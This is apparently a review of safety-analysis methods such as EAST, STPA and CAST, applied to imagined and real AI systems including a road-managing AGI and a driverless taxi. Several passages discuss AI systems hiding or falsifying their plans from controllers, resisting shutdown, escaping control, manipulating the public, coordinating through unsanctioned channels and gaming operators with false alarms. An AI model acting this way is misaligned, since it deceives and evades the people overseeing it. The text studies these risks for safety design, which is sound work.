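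The network can show that the controllers would not know MILTON's plans. To argue that MILTON would exploit their ignorance, which the network cannot show, the researchers rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that a sufficiently intelligent agent will adopt certain sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and preventing people from switching it off, whatever its main goal is. A reader who doubts the thesis can still accept that the controllers need the information. The researchers therefore recommend that designers let controllers see an AGI's view of the situation, including its data, simulations and plans.

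However, an intact link can still carry a false plan. If MILTON sent its controllers a harmless plan and carried out a different one, every item in the table would still have arrived. The researchers mention deliberate withholding and dishonesty, but an analyst who only removes information has no step for considering the effects of false information.

Some of the paper's more alarming scenarios come from links that work well. The researchers conclude that MILTON would probably have no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians, and would have to reach them through apps and the media. It might therefore use a social media campaign to force human drivers off the roads, or persuade insurers to raise their premiums. The researchers reached these scenarios by asking what an AGI could do with the well-connected nodes, which is useful but separate from breaking links.

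### MILTON's place in its own network

By the one-standard-deviation rule, MILTON is not a key agent in the social network. It falls short on all four measures, while personal apps exceed the cut-off on each:

| Measure | MILTON | Cut-off | Personal apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-degree | .59 | .71 | .84 |
| In-degree | .37 | .75 | .93 |
| Closeness | .71 | .76 | .84 |
| Betweenness | .024 | .030 | .054 |

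The two degree scores are shares of the other 32 agents, so MILTON sends information to 19 agents and receives it from 12. Twenty-six of the other agents receive information from more sources than MILTON. This is strange because the researchers say MILTON will depend on widespread monitoring to do its job.

This is partly because the measures don't account for authority, as with the army commander. MILTON can command thousands of vehicles through one link to "connected AVs". Operating the AGI and information about its behaviour are prominent in the other two networks. But a safety team that used key agents to set its priorities would start with the apps and the police, and might get to the AGI late. It would get to the human controllers even later, since they receive information from only nine agents.

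A more basic problem is that the paper reports 546 links in the social network, although its description of the network allows at most 64. According to the paper, the network includes only two-way interactions between MILTON and other agents, and omits those between, for example, road users and automated vehicles. With 33 agents, MILTON can have at most 32 outgoing and 32 incoming links.

A network of only those 64 links would have a density of 64/1,056, or about .06, and MILTON would score highest on every measure. In the published scores, however, the police send information to 26 agents, so the scores must come from a much fuller network. The most likely explanation is that the researchers drew the fuller network but broke only the links to and from MILTON. All the printed examples of risks between agents have MILTON at one end. MILTON has 31 links in the published scores. To produce 222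 risks, each would need to carry about seven items of information, which is plausible because the example links in the Hawk study carry eight.

If this explanation is right, the listed risks are still valid, but about 500 links remain unexamined. For example, a broken link between the police and the emergency services could leave an ambulance stuck behind a road closure even if MILTON worked well. The researchers acknowledge that leaving out interactions between other agents kept them from finding further risks, and they describe their results as a subset of the possible risks.

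### Who checked the analysis

One analyst broke all the links. A second reviewed the results, and the other researchers then revised and agreed on them. Nobody outside the team checked the networks or the risks. Reviewers can correct the entries on a finished list, but they are less likely to notice omissions than someone who makes a separate list. Reliability tests could show whether two analysts would break the same links and find the same risks.

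The researchers defend the lack of outside checks by saying that nobody was developing an AGI to manage roads, so no experts were available. That is true of MILTON as a whole, but experts on its parts were available. Traffic controllers know what they need to hear during a major incident, and AI engineers could say whether a system could report its "imagination" to anyone. The study drew on a control structure of Australian roads that ten specialists had reviewed, and a similar panel could have reviewed the new networks.

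No panel could have confirmed that the imagined system resembles a future one. The risks depend on assumptions such as government ownership, a single AGI for the whole state and human drivers still on the roads. If two companies ran competing AGIs, the list would have to include links between them. Researchers could test how much such assumptions matter by analysing two or three versions of the future and keeping the risks that appear in all of them.

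### An uncrewed combat aircraft

The same eight researchers also studied an imagined AGI-based system of uncrewed combat aircraft. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) first analysed it with WDA-BN alone in *It’s risk, Jim, but not as we know it*. They found that the most critical risks come from an AGI pursuing its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or becoming too intelligent for people to manage, rather than from poor performance.

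In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) used both WDA-BN and EAST-BL, and placed the risks in five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. For example, an aircraft that fails to recognise a target is performing sub-optimally, while one that destroys the target without regard for nearby civilians has a goal alignment problem. Enfeeblement usually means that people lose skills, or the ability to manage without the machine, because it does the work for them.

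Salmon and colleagues argue that existing defence design processes can deal with most of the performance risks. For the rest, they call for new controls on the developers of AGI, within the AGI itself, and in the wider sociotechnical system. Examples would be a licence for developers, a built-in limit on choosing targets, and an international treaty. The built-in limit is the least dependable against a super-intelligent machine, because it works only if the machine cannot remove or bypass it.

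They say that two of the categories, goal alignment and super-intelligence, are new to conventional safety management. This is only partly true of goal alignment. In their paper on the Hawk, Stanton and Harvey cite the official review of the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The review found that the organisation responsible had shifted towards business and financial targets at the expense of safety. Safety specialists therefore know what happens when one goal displaces another, although they have usually dealt with it in organisations, where an inspector can question the managers. The claim is stronger for super-intelligence, because safety management generally assumes that people can understand a system well enough to set limits on it.

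It is hard to tell how much the methods contributed to these findings. Before its analysis, *Forecasting emergent risks* lists several dangers that others had already proposed, including escape from human control, unsafe goals and poor goal alignment. Similar dangers appear in the results of both projects. The methods did make these dangers more specific, and a designer can do more with "the controllers do not receive MILTON's plans" than with "humans lose control". But the agreement between the two projects is weak evidence that the categories are right, because the same people worked on both, used the same methods and had read the same literature.

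### Links that nobody drew

EAST-BL removes links that the analysts have drawn, so it cannot reveal a link that nobody expected. Likewise, WDA-BN cannot reveal functions that are missing from the hierarchy. This matters more for AI agents than for valves or radios, because agents that can write to a shared file or web page can use it to message each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that AI agents at OpenAI had coordinated through an unsanctioned shared message board.

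Something similar could happen at the taxi company. Suppose the software in every taxi can add comments to a shared street map, so that other taxis avoid closed roads. The software in one taxi finds that operators answer faster when a request mentions a fire, and records this in a comment. Other taxis read the comment and start mentioning fires too. Soon the operators have a queue of false alarms, and a taxi that is really blocking a fire engine has to wait. The analyst's network contains only one taxi, so it has no link between taxis for her to break. Even if she had drawn that link, breaking it would have stopped the comment from spreading, so she still would not have found the problem.

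She could find some of these dangers by adding links as well as removing them. The taxi's five agents have 12 possible links that do not exist, and she could ask what would happen if each one did. MILTON's 33 agents have 510. Most would be harmless or absurd, but the exercise would make her consider, for instance, what MILTON might do with a direct link to every pedestrian's phone.

Even this would have led her to the comments on the map only if she had included the other taxis as agents. Someone who knows the software could tell her which files, maps and logs more than one agent can write to, and she could treat each as a possible link. The company would then have to keep checking what the taxis write there.

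## Tests of the methods: agreement, accuracy and cost

In the study of a road network run by an AGI, one analyst broke all the links and a second reviewed the results. If both had independently written lists from the same networks, comparing the lists would have measured the method's reliability, which is how closely repeated analyses of the same system agree. Intra-rater reliability is agreement between two analyses by the same person, usually some weeks apart, and inter-rater reliability is agreement between different people.

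Validity is how accurate the results are. A method can be reliable without being valid. For example, two analysts who know nothing about fire crews may write identical lists for the driverless taxi that both leave out the hose. Researchers test predictive validity by waiting to see which predicted risks lead to real events, which can take years if accidents are rare. They test concurrent validity by comparing the results with an existing standard, usually an analysis by experts.

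### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a panel of experts considers 100 things that might go wrong with the taxi and agrees that 20 are real risks. An analyst who hasn't seen the panel's verdicts then studies the taxi and picks 20 risks from the same 100.

| | Panel: real risk | Panel: not a real risk |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst lists it | 12 hits | 8 false alarms |
| Analyst does not list it | 8 misses | 72 correct rejections |

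Her hit rate is 12/20 = 60% and her false alarm rate is 8/80 = 10%. She agrees with the panel on 84 of the 100 items, but an analyst who listed nothing would agree on 80.

The Matthews correlation coefficient corrects for this by using all four counts. With *H* hits, *M* misses, *F* false alarms and *C* correct rejections, it is

(*HC* − *FM*) / √[(*H* + *F*)(*H* + *M*)(*C* + *F*)(*C* + *M*)].

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This analyst scores (12 × 72 − 8 × 8) / √(20 × 20 × 80 × 80) = 800/1,600 = 0.50. A researcher can measure reliability with the same formula by replacing the panel's verdicts with another analysis.

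A longer list can contain more real risks and still get a lower score. A second analyst who lists 40 risks, with 16 hits and 24 false alarms, scores only 0.41. The taxi company might still prefer her list, because the formula weights misses and false alarms equally, whereas in practice a miss may lead to a death and a false alarm may take an hour to read.

The score also depends on how many absurd possibilities are among the candidates. If the researcher adds 100 absurd ones and the first analyst rejects them all, her score rises from 0.50 to 0.56 although her list has not changed. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

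### STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of the methods that predict risks. Three groups of participants used STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS on two occasions. The researchers counted hits and false alarms to measure intra-rater reliability and concurrent validity.

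All three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but there were no statistically significant differences between the methods. One possible explanation is that STPA's longer lists contained more false alarms as well as more hits. This result does not prove that the methods are equally good, but it gives a company no reason to choose one for its accuracy.

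The test compared analysts with their own earlier work, so it did not measure whether two analysts would find the same risks. Two analysts would probably agree less, because they know different things about the system and because an analyst who repeats her own work may remember her first answers.

Two of the researchers had a stake in the outcome, because Stanton had proposed EAST-BL with Harvey and Salmon had helped create Net-HARMS. Their lukewarm verdict on their own methods is therefore more believable than praise would have been. *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) also reported weak to moderate scores for Net-HARMS, using the Matthews coefficient. The same five people did both studies, so the second result adds little independent support.

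Hulme and colleagues conclude that the methods are worth using once researchers have extended them to improve their reliability and validity. Until then, it seems reasonable to use any of the three to look for risks that a team might otherwise overlook, but not to treat the resulting list of risks as evidence that a system is safe.

### Several analysts are better than one

In Dallat and Salmon's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, individual participants in both groups performed poorly with Net-HARMS. Pooling each group's analyses was a fairly cheap way to improve validity significantly. Subject matter experts then judged that some of the false alarms might be credible risks. The standard used for scoring had apparently missed them, so low validity scores can reflect gaps in the standard as well as errors by the analysts.

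Pooling adds false alarms as well as hits. The table below shows the effect on the taxi's 100 candidates, assuming that every analyst has the first analyst's 60% hit rate and 10% false alarm rate, and that their errors are independent. The counts are averages, rounded to whole numbers.

| Analysts and rule | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 12 | 8 | 0.50 |
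| Two analysts, keep everything | 17 | 15 | 0.56 |
| Five analysts, keep everything | 20 | 33 | 0.46 |
| Five analysts, keep what at least two of them listed | 18 | 7 | 0.77 |

If a team keeps every item that any of five analysts lists, it finds practically every real risk, but false alarms outnumber the real risks. Keeping only the items that at least two analysts list removes most of the false alarms. It also removes one or two real risks, so a careful team would review the items listed by only one analyst before dropping them.

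Real analysts do not make independent errors. Five people who took the same course and have never worked with firefighters may all overlook the hose, and no voting rule can recover a risk that nobody listed. A mixed team that includes someone from the fire service should therefore gain more from pooling their lists than five similar specialists would.

### STPA and older hazard analyses

Researchers have often compared STPA with older techniques, and it usually does well. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security in autonomous maritime systems* summarises several comparisons. Two studies of autonomous ships, by Zhou and colleagues and by Johansen and Utne, concluded that STPA could cover the most important hazards. Bensaci and colleagues compared it with bow-tie analysis, which sets out the causes of a hazardous event on one side of a diagram and its consequences on the other.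 They judged STPA superior for groups of mobile robots but recommended using both methods.

Sun and colleagues reached a more balanced conclusion when they applied four methods to automatic braking in cars, finding that each had advantages and disadvantages. The methods were STPA, failure mode and effects analysis, FRAM, and a hazard and operability study, in which a team uses guide words such as "more" and "reverse" to imagine departures from the intended design.

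These verdicts are about coverage, meaning which kinds of hazard a method can reveal. Coverage differs from validity as Hulme and colleagues measured it, because a method that covers more may also produce more false alarms. The result can also depend on the analyst, since an enthusiast for STPA who applies both it and an older method will probably take more care over the STPA.

Another way to judge the methods is by what happens after organisations use them. Jackson, Read and colleagues (2025) review the applications and outcomes of a family of methods that includes STAMP, FRAM and cognitive work analysis in *Systems Human Factors and Ergonomics Methods*. Wide use is weak evidence of accuracy, since a method can become popular because it is well taught or a regulator likes it. The taxi company could collect better evidence by keeping its list of predicted risks and recording whether each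 incident on the road was on it.

### CAST: from the accident back to the controls

CAST is the accident-analysis form of STAMP. An investigator using it models the hierarchy of organisations and people who were supposed to control the hazard, finds where control failed, works out why each unsafe action happened, and proposes remedies. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues describe the investigator sorting the failures into three groups.

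- **Inadequate enforcement of constraints.** After the taxi has stopped on the hose, she would find that nobody at the company had set a limit on the age of images.
- **Inadequate execution of a command.** She would find nothing here, because the taxi followed the approved path exactly.
- **Inadequate or missing feedback.** The images reached the operator four seconds late, and her console did not show when the camera had taken them.

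She then examines the key people more closely, including the context of their decisions and any flaws in their mental models. The operator believed the lane was clear, and other taxis were waiting for her.

Stanton and colleagues note that the control structure takes time and knowledge to build, that complex human and organisational factors are hard to place in it, and that the method assumes a hierarchy that may not exist. For example, neither the fire service nor the taxi company is above the other.

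*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) gave CAST a more detailed test than any of the predictive methods described above received. It used the Uber collision in Tempe to compare CAST with AcciMap and AcciNet. In AcciMap, the investigator places contributory factors at levels from equipment up to government and draws lines between those that influenced each other. AcciNet is a newer method based on task networks.

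Thirty people who worked in human factors or safety completed the trial. The paper calls them expert analysts, but they did not need experience of the three methods. At a one-day workshop they trained in each method and practised it for 30 minutes in small groups on the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Each person then had an hour to analyse the Uber collision with that method, working alone under exam conditions. They repeated the whole procedure four weeks later.

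All three methods produced weak to moderate correlations. They did not differ significantly in how closely participants' results matched their own from a month earlier. Agreement among ten of the participants was significantly higher with CAST than with the other two methods, and the paper recommends CAST for practitioners who work alone or in small teams.

CAST's advantage may come partly from the materials. Its users received a finished control structure, a spreadsheet with the controllers and the control and feedback mechanisms already filled in, and 17 contributory factors to classify. AcciMap's users had to assign 37 factors to eight levels and draw the links between them. People who make fewer decisions from a shorter list will tend to agree more. The researchers supplied the factors to isolate the effect of the methods, but this meant that nobody had to discover a cause or build a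 control structure. In a real investigation, two CAST users could easily disagree about the causes and the control structure.

An earlier study by Goncalves Filho and colleagues, which the 2023 paper summarises, also favoured CAST. Across four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, the causes identified overlapped by 65% when analysts used CAST and 38% when they used AcciMap. Igene and colleagues later had three teams analyse the same healthcare case with AcciMap, and they drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links. The teams agreed more about the people and physical processes directly involved than about the organisations above them. This is a problem for analyses of AI because developers and regulators make many of the decisions that matter.

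Analysts' results need to be accurate as well as consistent. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) compared participants' results for CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet with an expert analysis. The three methods achieved similar, moderate scores, and the researchers judged the methods' validity unsatisfactory.

### Eight analyses of the Uber collision

Stanton and colleagues applied eight methods to the same collision to choose one for a proposed UK road accident investigation body. The methods included CAST and a version of EAST called Broken Nodes, which produced the EAST results described earlier. They did not include STPA, which is used to identify hazards before an accident happens.

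| Method | Main findings | What it leaves out or handles poorly |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 39 decisions, actions and events at eight levels, from missing international standards to the road itself | Gradual drift from safe to unsafe practice |
| CAST | Failures at every level, including the lack of rules for testing automated vehicles | Environmental factors and complex human factors |
| EAST Broken Nodes | Failed tasks, agents and information in three linked networks | One of the six standard system levels |
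| FRAM | 7 of 13 functions did not behave as safe operation required | Government and regulators |
| Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) | Too many tasks for one driver; Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour | Government and regulators |
| Fault tree analysis | The pedestrian's choice of crossing point, the disabled emergency braking and the driver's late response, with reasons for each | Interactions and simultaneous events |
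| Bow-tie | Six threats and the defences that failed to stop them | Interactions, policy and regulation |
| Sequential Timed Event Plotting (STEP) | The order of events for each participant | Management, regulators and the workplace |

The older methods were better than their reputation suggests. The fault tree included the driver's alleged phone use and the likely reasons for it, such as eight-hour shifts alone in a car that mostly drove itself, and complacency about the automation. CAST identified missing rules and standards that the fault tree did not, but most of the failures it found concerned control rather than feedback, so an investigator reading only the CAST results might pay too little attention to what Uber's managers knew about their drivers' behaviour.

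Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap, which did best overall on their criteria. However, two of the four sets of criteria came from a 1997 paper by Jens Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap, and they acknowledge that its high score on one of these sets is perhaps unsurprising. They also did the analyses themselves and rated how practical each method was. They found little or no published information on the reliability and validity of most of the eight methods.

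None of the methods corrected mistakes in the evidence. The researchers had to work from a short preliminary report and news coverage, and they believed the road was unlit. Several of their analyses include the darkness, and their recommendations include better highway lighting. But street lighting illuminated the road, according to the final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), quoted by Appicharla (2024) in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*. Stanton and colleagues also wrote that the software identified the pedestrian on the third attempt. According to the NTSB, it detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path.

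The NTSB's conclusions provide a rough check on the other analyses. It gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it named included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Together, the HFACS, fault tree and CAST analyses contain a version of each of these. This counts in favour of combining methods, although one group of researchers produced all the analyses and may have carried ideas from one to the next.

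### Why explaining is easier than predicting

An investigator who knows that the taxi stopped on the hose can work back to the late images and ignore the thousands of other details of the street that made no difference. An analyst working before the accident has to pick out the hose from among traffic cones, smoke, puddles, ladders and bystanders, without knowing whether any of them will matter.

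Appicharla describes a further difficulty, hindsight bias. People who know an outcome exaggerate how far others could have foreseen it, and they do not notice how much this knowledge has changed their view. An analyst using CAST may therefore see the Uber collision as inevitable because they already know it happened, rather than because of a strength of CAST.

A fairer test of prediction would use a system whose accidents the researchers know about but the analysts don't. The researchers could describe an automated vehicle programme under an invented name, leave out what happened, and ask one group to apply STPA and another to apply an older method. They would score each group on the share of actual causes it identified and the number of false alarms. They would have to choose an obscure accident, because most people in the field would recognise the Tempe accident.

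The accident studies used a human-AI team as their case, though a poorly designed one. The software drove the Uber car, and the design relied on the driver to intervene in an emergency. But the studies tested how people explain a single failure of that team after the event. The 2023 trial also supplied the factors, so the analysts did not have to work out how the driver and the software affected each other.

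Lynas and Haight, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, come closest on the predictive side. They assessed four techniques, including STPA, preliminary hazard analysis and an extended form of failure mode and effects analysis, on people working around autonomous haulage, on autonomous longwall mining, and on remotely controlled processing plants. They wanted to know which techniques were both effective and acceptable to users. A technique that users find quick and familiar may still miss important hazards. The remotely controlled plants resemble the taxi company's control centre, although taxis, unlike a processing plant, can drive into a street where firefighters are working.

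### Language models as analysts

Language models can produce long lists of hazards in minutes. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help apply a modified form of STPA to a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. They started with 20 groups the assistant could affect, including local businesses and trail management organisations, and identified 145 losses. From these they obtained 1,159 hazards, which GPT-4o merged into 50 under human supervision. Analysing all the losses cost less than two dollars.

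Hong and colleagues say they would not otherwise have anticipated many of the hazards, such as the assistant recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. A park ranger would probably have thought of this, but many software teams have nobody with that expertise.

Some of the printed results fall short of the *STPA Handbook*'s standards. One hazard is that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", which is a missing remedy, not a dangerous state. Another is that the system does not personalise recommendations effectively, which almost repeats the loss it is supposed to explain. One unsafe control action is that upgrading the language model too early "can destabilize operations", but it does not specify when an upgrade would be too early. Even after merging, the list of hazards is five times as long as the maximum of ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend.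 Hong and colleagues themselves found some suggested safeguards impractical, costly or not effective enough, and they kept people in charge of judging relevance.

The paper illustrates its proposed approach with one example and does not test it against experts. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and a current one might avoid these mistakes. Researchers could settle that question with the tests described above, but not with the developers' claims. They could run the same language model twice to measure its reliability, then score its list against one that experts had written without seeing the model's.

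Running a language model five times is a poor substitute for pooling the work of five analysts, because all five runs come from the same training and may miss the same hazards. The model may be more useful as one extra member of a human team. The people should write their own lists first, since a long, fluent draft from the model could steer them towards the hazards it contains. Carlucci and colleagues warned of this effect in their study of a coding agent.

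### What an analysis costs

In the 2023 trial, 30 people spent an hour using each of three methods on two occasions, a total of 180 hours of analysis. The one-hour sessions are a poor guide to how long a real investigation takes, because the researchers had already collected the evidence, listed the causes and, for CAST, drawn the control structure.

Building the model can take much longer. Drawing the EAST networks for the imagined AGI that manages roads took 12 person-days, not counting the earlier workshops or the work of breaking the links.

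Training also takes effort. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced its staff to STPA through six seminars, four workshops and a discussion forum, to teach them to review analyses submitted by nuclear companies. The participants showed that they could learn the concepts, but this took much more effort than the one-day workshops in the accident study, where people had half an hour to practise each method. Longer training might have raised the scores in that study.

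Language models shift much of the work from writing to checking. If an analyst spent one minute on each of the 1,159 hazards in the hiking example, she would need more than 19 hours to read a list that cost less than two dollars to produce. Letting the language model merge the hazards first saves most of that time, but she then has to trust that it has not obscured an important hazard with a vague description.

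Dallat and Salmon's results suggest that a company with only two days of analyst time for the taxi would do better with two people who work separately for a day each and then combine their lists than with one person who works for two days. A firefighter who had learned the basics of the method would be a good choice for the second person, who need not be another safety specialist.

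## What the methods leave out of human-AI teamwork

Two analysts who pool their lists can still record only what their method can represent. Task trees, control structures and networks have no obvious way to represent how much the remote operator trusts the taxi's software, or what happens after the operator or the software misinterprets the other.

### What teamwork requires

The "Big Five" theory of human teamwork, which Eduardo Salas and colleagues published in 2005, offers a starting list of components: leadership, monitoring each other's performance, backing each other up, adaptability and an orientation towards the team. These depend on shared mental models, mutual trust and closed-loop communication, in which the receiver confirms a message and the sender checks the confirmation.

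*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, draws on this theory and on seven decades of other human factors research. It sets out 165 requirements for AI assistants in cockpits and control towers, although its own breakdown adds up to 167. Most are questions for designers, such as whether the person can reject a task that the AI assigns, or has enough information to take over safely if the AI unexpectedly hands back control. The requirements come from a research project and are not binding. Only 11 of them concern teamworking itself, which the paper calls possibly the area most urgently in need of research.

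The project tried the requirements on three prototypes, usually spending a full day with each design team. For an assistant that helps a lone pilot recover from a sudden shock, such as a lightning strike, the review turned up 27 issues. The teams found the exercise useful, but the project did not compare them with teams that worked without the questions, so nobody knows how many of the 27 issues the designers would have found anyway.

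The European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes cooperation, in which the AI follows a fixed division of tasks to help a person reach their own goal, from collaboration, in which the two pursue a shared goal and redivide the tasks as they go. The agency expects a shared understanding of the situation only in collaboration. The taxi's software cooperates by this definition, since it proposes a path and waits. Yet the hose accident happens because the operator's picture of the lane is out of date and the software cannot correct it. A designer should therefore not drop the requirement for shared understanding just because the AI has a modest role.

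Four needs run through this research. Team members have to predict each other, direct each other, trust each other to the right degree, and repair misunderstandings. The three methods can represent parts of each:

| Need | Task tree | Control structure | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual prediction | Gives the planned order of tasks, but not what each agent expects | Records what the operator believes about the software; the reverse appears only in STPA's team extension | Shows who knows the taxi's path, but not whether the taxi will keep to it |
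| Mutual direction | Includes "approve a route" as a task, but not who must obey | Shows commands clearly, but treats warnings and requests as feedback | Shows that a channel exists, but not who has authority |
| Well-judged trust | Can include a task of checking the software's work | Can record an overconfident belief behind a bad command | Draws the same link whether or not the receiver trusts the sender |
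| Repair | Can include it in a plan, if the analyst foresees the misunderstanding | Shows whether a correction can reach someone able to act on it | Shows which agents can both send to and receive from each other |

In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) call an agent predictable if others can reasonably rely on its actions and intentions when they plan their own. The fire officer beside the taxi cannot rely on it in this way. An analyst can find part of the problem in the EAST table of who has what information, where the officer has no entry for the taxi's path. But the officer also needs to know whether the taxi will stop if he steps in front of it, and the table does not cover that because it lists only the facts that agents hold at one moment.

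Directing an AI teammate can take more than a command. In 2002, NASA introduced an AI system to schedule the activities of its Mars rovers. According to Johnson and Vera, engineers typically entered 500 to 700 activities and as many constraints, then pressed a button marked "Plan All". The optimiser rearranged everything, which made the plan so hard to check or change that the engineers called the system "the blender". Specialists in human-computer interaction added a way to pin activities in place, as the engineers had asked. After watching the engineers work, though, the specialists saw that it would be better for the software to improve the plan while changing the engineers' own arrangement as little as possible. With that change, the engineers produced plans much faster than anyone had expected. Vera led work on the rovers' mission software, so this is an insider's account.

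An analyst using a control structure diagram would probably have recommended the pin, because the diagram makes a missing command easy to see. The better solution changed how the software responded to what the engineers were already doing, without adding a command.

Trust is harder to represent because the right amount varies from task to task. The taxi's software recognises pedestrians well but cannot recognise flat hoses, yet the operator sees the same neat line on her screen whichever is ahead. Johnson and Vera call this "invisible incompetence". An analyst can add a task of checking the path, or write a loss scenario in which the operator is overconfident, but neither can show that she trusts the software about the right amount with pedestrians and far too much with hoses.

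Suppose the fire officer waves to mean "go back" and the operator takes it to mean "come through". The taxi creeps forward and the officer holds up both palms. Somebody has to notice that the two signals conflict, stop the taxi, find out what he meant and confirm it with him. The control structure shows that his correction reaches the operator only as part of an image that is four seconds old, and the network shows that nobody can ask him anything. Together, the methods describe quite well whether the misunderstanding can be repaired, but they leave out the exchange needed to repair it, in which each step depends on what the other party made of the last one.

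### Work that reorganises itself

Suppose the taxi's data link fails completely. The fire officer knocks on the window, the passenger phones the company, and the operator explains how to release the brakes so that firefighters can push the car. Nobody planned this division of work. In *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, Naikar, Brady and colleagues (2023) argue that such improvisation is normal in complex work and that designers should support it.

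They start from the premise that people cannot know in advance everything that will need doing, and so change or abandon their plans. AI systems are also becoming able to do more of the tasks that people do, and at any moment either may be better placed to act. Tasks will therefore pass back and forth, or both will work on them at once. Designers cannot specify all these shifts beforehand, and a central authority cannot keep up with them, so the team has to be self-organising, with a structure that emerges from how its members respond to each other.

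Field studies of human teams support the first part of this argument. In one, most of the firefighters interviewed reported breaking standard procedures to serve the operation's larger goals. In another, crews on US Navy aircraft carriers moved from a rigid hierarchy to flat, informal arrangements without anyone planning or ordering the change. It is unclear whether teams that include AI systems can do the same, because the software has to cope with team members who switch roles without notice.

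Naikar and colleagues say that traditional models of human-automation interaction cannot easily accommodate such work. They mainly criticize Fitts's list and the "levels of automation", a ten-step scale from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone. Both models cover one person, one machine and one task, and assume that either the person or the machine does it. A study of military transport scheduling shows the weakness of this assumption. The computer's options were usually out of date because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, kept changing. When people could adjust the computer's settings and add their own options, they considered a wider range of solutions than they might have found alone.

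A second objection is that descriptions of how people work now are event-dependent, because they cover only the occasions somebody observed, and device-dependent, because they cover only work with today's tools. Both limits matter for AI, since analysts have had few chances to watch people work with it.

The paper does not discuss HTA, STPA or EAST, but its objections apply to all three, most strongly to an EAST network built from transcripts of one operation. They apply less to the upper levels of an HTA, because "get the taxi and its passenger safely out of the street" remains the goal when the link fails. They apply least to STPA's safety constraints, which hold whoever moves the taxi. But STPA's control structure is no longer accurate, because it has no arrow from the firefighters to the wheels.

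### Cognitive work analysis

As an alternative, Naikar and colleagues propose cognitive work analysis, which Jens Rasmussen and others developed in the 1980s and 1990s. It has five parts and describes the limits within which people and machines can organise the work for themselves.

| Part | Question | Example from the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Work domain analysis | What is the system for, and what does it have to work with? | Keep people safe; cameras, intercom, road space |
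| Activity analysis | What has to happen in situations that recur? | Establish whether the lane is clear |
| Strategies analysis | In what different ways could that happen? | Study the images; ask the passenger; ask the fire officer; send the taxi back the way it came |
| Social organisation and cooperation analysis | Who could do it? | The operator, the passenger or the fire officer |
| Actor competencies analysis | What would each of them need? | The fire officer needs to know how the taxi will respond to him |

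The first three parts leave out who does the work, which keeps the analyst from assuming too early that a task belongs to the operator or the software. In the fourth part, the analyst identifies who could do each task, whereas a function allocation table records who will do it. If three agents could do each of five tasks, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to divide the tasks. The analyst rules out agents who cannot do a task rather than listing every arrangement, and the designers try to support the arrangements that remain.

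This lets a team carry on when one member is missing, but it is also dangerous because more agents can act at once, which is how the operator and the software sent the taxi along two different paths. A designer who gives the fire officer a way to move the taxi should also use one of STPA's team extensions to look for conflicts with the operator.

Other uses of the framework provide some evidence for it. In experiments, workers performed better with displays based on its concepts than with conventional ones. Designers have also used parts of it to organise crews for military aircraft, and Naikar worked on two of those designs. Naikar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated its use for self-organising teams of people and AI, and that how to account for the properties of intelligent machines needs further work. They also acknowledge the effort that five analyses of a whole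 system require. In their experience, a broad understanding of the work shaped the final design of an aircraft crew more than the details did, so they suggest trying coarser analyses, though they cannot rule out that the details helped.

### Is the discipline keeping up?

Naikar and colleagues want their discipline to use different methods, but de Winter and Eisma (2025) doubt the discipline itself. In *Ergonomics and human factors*, they argue that it lags behind AI, clings to the achievements of the last century and is in decline. They say other disciplines are answering important questions about human-AI collaboration, often without human factors specialists. In their view, membership numbers and conference attendance show activity but not necessarily impact.

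*Whither Human Factors in the Era of AI?* (2025) defends the discipline against two articles in the journal *Ergonomics* that seemed to question its purpose and necessity. *Are humans still necessary?* (2025) also argues that human factors specialists have a vital role in improving partnerships between people and AI. It used a debate, opinion polls, round-table discussions and questions to AI systems, and concluded that people will probably remain essential for complex decisions, creativity and ethical judgement.

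Opinions gathered this way are weak evidence about the future of work, and specialists have an interest in the answer. Defending the discipline also doesn't answer Naikar and colleagues' objections to particular methods. The history of the rover planner gives each side some support. Watching people work, a long-standing human factors practice, revealed what was wrong. But the observers were specialists in human-computer interaction, and they then had to work with AI engineers to change the algorithm.

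### Interdependence analysis

The Eurocontrol paper accepts that analysts can use STPA and similar methods to find hazards in human-AI systems. But it says the methods lack an account of when a particular kind of AI is likely to fail, and an account of how people and AI fail together. Several methods could supply part of the second account.

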